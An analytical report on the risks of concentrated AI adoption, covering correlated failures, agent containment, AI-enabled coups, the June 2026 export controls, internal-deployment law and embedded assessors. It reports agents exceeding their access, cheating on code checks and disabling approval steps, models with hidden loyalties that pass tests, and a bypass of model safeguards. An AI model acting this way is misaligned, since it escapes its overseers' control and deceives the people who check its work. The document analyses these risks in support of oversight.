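Insurance works badly if many customers can have losses at the same time. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, each with a 1% chance of a $10 million loss each year. It expects to pay $100 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will almost never pay more than $200 million. If every loss comes from a flaw in one model that all the clients use, it will pay nothing in 99 years out of 100, on average, and $10 billion in the remaining one. An insurer that noticed this would charge a lot more or refuse to cover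 the risk.

The reply is therefore right about what concentrated users could do, especially inside their own firms. It is weaker for failures that spread through a shared supplier, because each firm's precautions do little to protect the others.

### Safety work for heavy users

Research on keeping agents within authorised limits would become more valuable, since heavy users' agents would still have wide access. This includes training agents to stay within those limits and building systems that block them when they overstep. The agent that read Slack messages could do so only because a working credential was within its reach. GPT-6 Astra was flagged more often than GPT-5.6 Sol for searching for credentials, though less often overall. A firm can give each agent a temporary credential for one task and require a person to approve changes to live systems. The approval process must be outside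 the agent's control, since in one flagged case GPT-6 Astra switched off approval for individual actions and then scheduled an automation.

Checking AI-written code would matter more too, and Vaid's results suggest some simple improvements. A system could mark code as accepted only after it passes hidden tests that the agent can't read. It could also remove rejected cheats from the shared record, though nobody has yet shown that this stops cheating from spreading. AI reviewers look promising, since the one in Vaid's experiment approved only 1 of 172 cheats, even though it was the same model as the agents. But these cheats were fairly crude, and a model reviewing code might miss the same subtle flaws that another copy of it missed while writing the code.

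A firm can limit the damage from flaws that get through by releasing updates in stages. If CrowdStrike had first sent its update to 1% of the machines eventually affected, it would have disabled about 85,000 instead of 8.5 million. This works only for failures that show up quickly, so it wouldn't stop a hidden back door.

Using a variety of models would limit shared failures, but a bank that runs two models has to test and secure both. If one is worse, the bank also accepts more small errors in exchange for a lower chance of a very large one. Individual banks have little reason to do this, because much of the benefit goes to the rest of the system. Researchers could help by measuring how often different models make the same mistake, to estimate *ρ*. Variety is also useful in an emergency. Axios reported that when Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, investigated an attack in July,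 the guardrails on American frontier models got in the way, so it used the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead.

Incident reporting within a sector may be the cheapest of these measures. A-Team Insight reports that the Financial Stability Board wants supervisors to keep registers of critical services and monitor incidents at the suppliers. It also points to FIRE, an existing standard format for reporting financial incidents. For AI agents, a useful report would give the model and version, what the agent had permission to do, and how someone noticed the problem. Firms may resist because a report can embarrass them or help attackers, so a regulator might have to collect the reports in confidence. With few heavy users, each would see serious failures too rarely to learn much alone. If 50 banks each had one serious failure every five years, a shared register would record ten a year.

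## Concentrated power and the loss of outside scrutiny

Narrow adoption would make it easier for a small group to seize power with AI, because the group could have abilities that nobody else could match or even test. Fewer outsiders would also be able to notice. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting independent assessors work inside their offices. This makes up for some of the lost scrutiny, but it is voluntary, and the companies can redact what the assessors publish.

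### How a few people could take over a country

Anyone planning a coup has to persuade many people to go along with it. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners wanted elite troops to storm the Russian parliament building in Moscow, but the troops refused and the coup collapsed within three days. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI systems more capable than people could remove the need for this cooperation. It warns of AI workforces loyal to a few leaders, AI systems with hidden loyalties, and small groups with exclusive access to the most capable systems.

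Soldiers, police and officials might refuse a president's illegal orders, but a president could give their work to loyal AI systems that would obey. Each step might look like ordinary modernisation. An army might buy drones that need no pilots, and a ministry might automate its casework. After some years, nobody would be left whose refusal could stop an illegal order.

A hidden loyalty starts at the developer, when someone with enough influence over training makes a model secretly serve one person. The model behaves normally in tests and may pass the loyalty on to later models it helps train. If the armed forces then build those models into their weapons, that person could control the weapons without the generals knowing.

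With exclusive access, the leaders of a company or government project keep the strongest model for themselves and run many copies of it to plan strategy, hack rivals, design weapons or win over officials. They don't need to build any hidden behavior into the model to do this.

| Route to power | Does it need few users? | Effect of narrow adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Loyal AI workforce | No, it needs deep use by one government | Small, since a government is a single customer |
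| Hidden loyalty | No, wide use extends its reach | Fewer places for the model to act, but fewer outsiders to catch it |
| Exclusive access | Yes | Makes it more likely |

The value of exclusive access depends on how far ahead the group is. Suppose a developer's internal model is three months ahead of its public one. If open-weight models trail the public one by three to seven months, as recent estimates suggest, the developer is six to ten months ahead of anyone who relies on them. That is a short time to take over a country, but the group could keep its lead by replacing the model with a better one every few months. It would probably also have far more computing power than its opponents, so it could run more copies.

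These coup scenarios involve AI systems much more capable than those of 2026, and armies still consist mostly of people. If narrow adoption kept AI out of the armed forces, a group with exclusive access would still have to win over or intimidate human soldiers. Narrow adoption could therefore make a coup attempt more likely but also harder to complete.

An attempted coup could also give a misaligned model a chance to take power itself. A commenter on the LessWrong post of *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that plotters would have to trust the AI to seize power for them, and couldn't easily use people to keep it under control. If so, work on preventing coups and misalignment protects against some of the same disasters.

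### Who should have the best models?

Restricting access to a model keeps it from some criminals but also removes a check on those who still have it. Courts, newspapers, opposition parties and rival companies are more likely to detect and resist a plot to seize power if they have similar models. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers share their strongest systems with several parties.

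Wide access offers less protection when an ability favours the attacker. A newspaper can use a model to help expose a forged document, but helping a million people design pathogens doesn't protect any of them from the others.

Vetted access is a compromise, since breaking a monopoly may take only dozens of independent organisations rather than a billion users. But a developer would have to choose those organisations for that purpose. Anthropic's programmes for security teams and life scientists aren't aimed at parliamentary committees or investigative newspapers. This gap matters little while the public can buy nearly the same model with safeguards, but it would matter much more if a developer withheld a model entirely.

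Under state control, officials could overrule a company's chief executive, and voters could remove the officials. The danger is that the state already has the army, so a president who also controlled the best AI would have most of what is needed for a loyal workforce. The developer's own rules might not constrain the president for long. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, report that Anthropic wanted extra guardrails on military use of its models. After contract talks broke down, the Defense Department declared the company a supply-chain risk in March and began seeking other suppliers.

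### The export controls of June 2026

In June, the US government used export controls to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign staff, because export law can treat giving a foreigner access to a technology inside the United States as an export.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the main dates:

| Date | Event |
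|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of partners |
| 12 June | The government bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic suspends them for all users |
| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to users worldwide |

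The order applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off Americans too. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need such checks. A developer with these checks could obey a similar order by cutting off only foreigners. That would cause less disruption at home, which might make the next order easier to impose.

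The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic said that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. The company trained a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged harmless programming requests more often.

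Outsiders have had to rely mostly on Anthropic's account. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of its concern, and officials provided only verbal evidence of the bypass. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but if its account is right, the government withdrew a product used by hundreds of millions of people over something older models could already do.

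After the partial restoration on 26 June, the government could choose who used Mythos 5. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed its release to "certain trusted partners" in a letter, and Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners when the controls ended. At the administration's request, OpenAI also initially limited GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. For a few days, officials had a large say in who could use the newest models from two leading developers, although older models and other companies' products remained available.

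Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in law. It also promised officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. Earlier access should improve testing, but it also lets a government that already has an army and intelligence agencies see new abilities before the public knows about them.

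### What public release can reveal

Developers have long said that gradual public release is a way to learn. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) argued that releasing a series of steadily better systems gives people and institutions time to understand them and adapt. Users try things that no tester thought of, and journalists and researchers can publish what they find without asking the developer.

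Having many users helps most with finding rare faults. Suppose a fault appears once in every million uses, and one in a thousand people who see it report it. With 100 million uses a day, someone would report it about every ten days. If 200 approved organisations each used the model 1,000 times a day, the first report would take almost 14 years on average. Expert users could make up much of the difference if they reported faults more often. At one report for every ten faults, a report would arrive about every 50 days, though it might go only to the developer.

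Fable 5 is an ambiguous example. Government and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards before it was released, yet the dispute over the Amazon bypass began within three days of release, which suggests that release brought new information. But the researchers worked for a large company that was also one of Anthropic's approved partners, so they might have found the same bypass under a narrower release.

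Outsiders mattered when Anthropic planned to weaken Fable 5's answers on some AI research without telling users. Researchers could object because they were customers. If Anthropic had kept the model for its own staff, few outsiders would have had a reason to ask how it behaved.

Public release can't reveal faults that appear only when a model works inside the company. A user asking for a recipe won't discover that the model tampers with training code when given access to it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model, for example on whether its monitors cover every place where the model runs. Even an expert with unlimited access to the public version couldn't check those procedures.

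### What the law requires for internal use

Most product law applies when a company sells something, so it fits poorly with a model that may never go on sale. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines American and European rules as they stood in January 2026. It identifies unclear coverage, checks too infrequent for models that change constantly, and regulators who can't independently find out what a company is running.

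California's SB 53 and the EU rules both reach internal use to some extent:

| | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| What brings internal use under the rules | Several duties mention internal use, one only if it is "extensive" | Putting a system into service for the company's "own use" |
| Regular information for regulators | Confidential summaries of internal-use risks every quarter | Mainly a general description of the company's safety process |
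| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Report even if the company never releases the model |

California's law doesn't define "extensive", so a developer could argue that months of use in research fall short of it. The law does require large developers to explain how they assess the risk of a model getting around oversight during internal use. It also protects employees responsible for handling safety risks if they report concerns, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel. New York's similar RAISE Act requires incident reports within 72 hours and makes developers register with the state, but has no equivalent protection for whistleblowers.

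The quarterly summaries may be the most useful of these duties, because they are required even when there has been no accident. But regulators receive no underlying test data and can't independently check what the company tells them. A model can also change a lot in a quarter. If daily adjustments each made it 1% better at some task, no single change would look important, but after 60 working days it would be about 80% better.

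The European rules are harder to interpret. They exempt systems built solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper think using AI to speed up commercial model development shouldn't qualify. They also think the rules would cover most internal models once a developer connects them to tools and starts using them, because the law then treats them as if they were on the market. Yet they say regulators would mainly get the general safety framework for these models, since the detailed report is due only when a model goes on the market. If internal use counts as going on the market, the developer would seem to have to submit the detailed report too. A regulator or court may have to settle this.

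The proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would let the Energy Department demand code, training data and model weights, but officials would first need to know which company to ask. The Act's ban on deploying a model without complying would apply only when the developer makes the model available outside the company. A company could therefore break the law for years with an internal model unless an employee reported it.

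### Assessors inside the companies

Embedded assessors work inside a developer, with access closer to an employee's than a customer's, so they can see things that the law doesn't require companies to disclose. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to hosting them in September 2026, citing the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Sam Altman, his counterpart at OpenAI, promised the same.

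The agreements that followed differ in scope:

| Assessor | Team and duration | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Risk assessments, which METR will publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models subvert their own or their successors' controls |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks on site | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception |

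Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Assessors can see that information and give the public their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic supplies the METR team with equipment and workspace and can require the team to redact certain sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic has no veto over METR's reports.

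Redaction can still leave the public with little to check, as it did with METR's November assessment of research at Anthropic. METR could at least say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. In METR's February and March study of four developers, redactions had hardly affected the evidence behind its conclusions. The November assessment covered how fast Anthropic's research was going, which is more useful for competitors to know, so the most important facts about automated research may also be the hardest to publish.

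OpenAI's programme also includes METR and the interpretability company Goodfire. Under the terms described in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the assessors can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work publicly is essential to the agreement. If Apollo couldn't explain those limits, readers might mistake a narrow investigation for a general finding that nothing is wrong.

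The programme falls short of Altman's promise. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), it appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access he had offered. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but agrees that the promise remains unmet. He hopes the pilot will lead to something broader.

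Some critics doubt that even full access would be enough. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, that its people are too close to AI company employees, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR acknowledges strong social ties between some of its staff and people at AI companies, but it has publicly criticised Anthropic's safety case, which is evidence that its oversight is more than a formality. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because an AI company can respond to a bad report by declining to renew a voluntary agreement, while a bank can't dismiss its government supervisors.

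Funding is another weak point. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in independent evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges in the announcement that there is no settled way to fund such work and no standard for what assessors should see. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses deploy AI, so it has its own reason to want customers to trust the models.

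Outside checks may soon become more common. Anthropic says that it and the other companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. OpenAI presents its pilot as meeting its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz finds that plausible. If OpenAI is right, a company can keep the pledge without giving assessors anything close to an employee's access.

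Auditors and assessors could also miss a plot by a company's own leaders. Apollo and Transluce plan to look mainly for models that deceive people or escape control, but a model helping the company's chief executive seize power might be following instructions. To catch that, an assessor would need records of what senior staff ask the strongest models to do, and neither organisation's announced plan mentions them.
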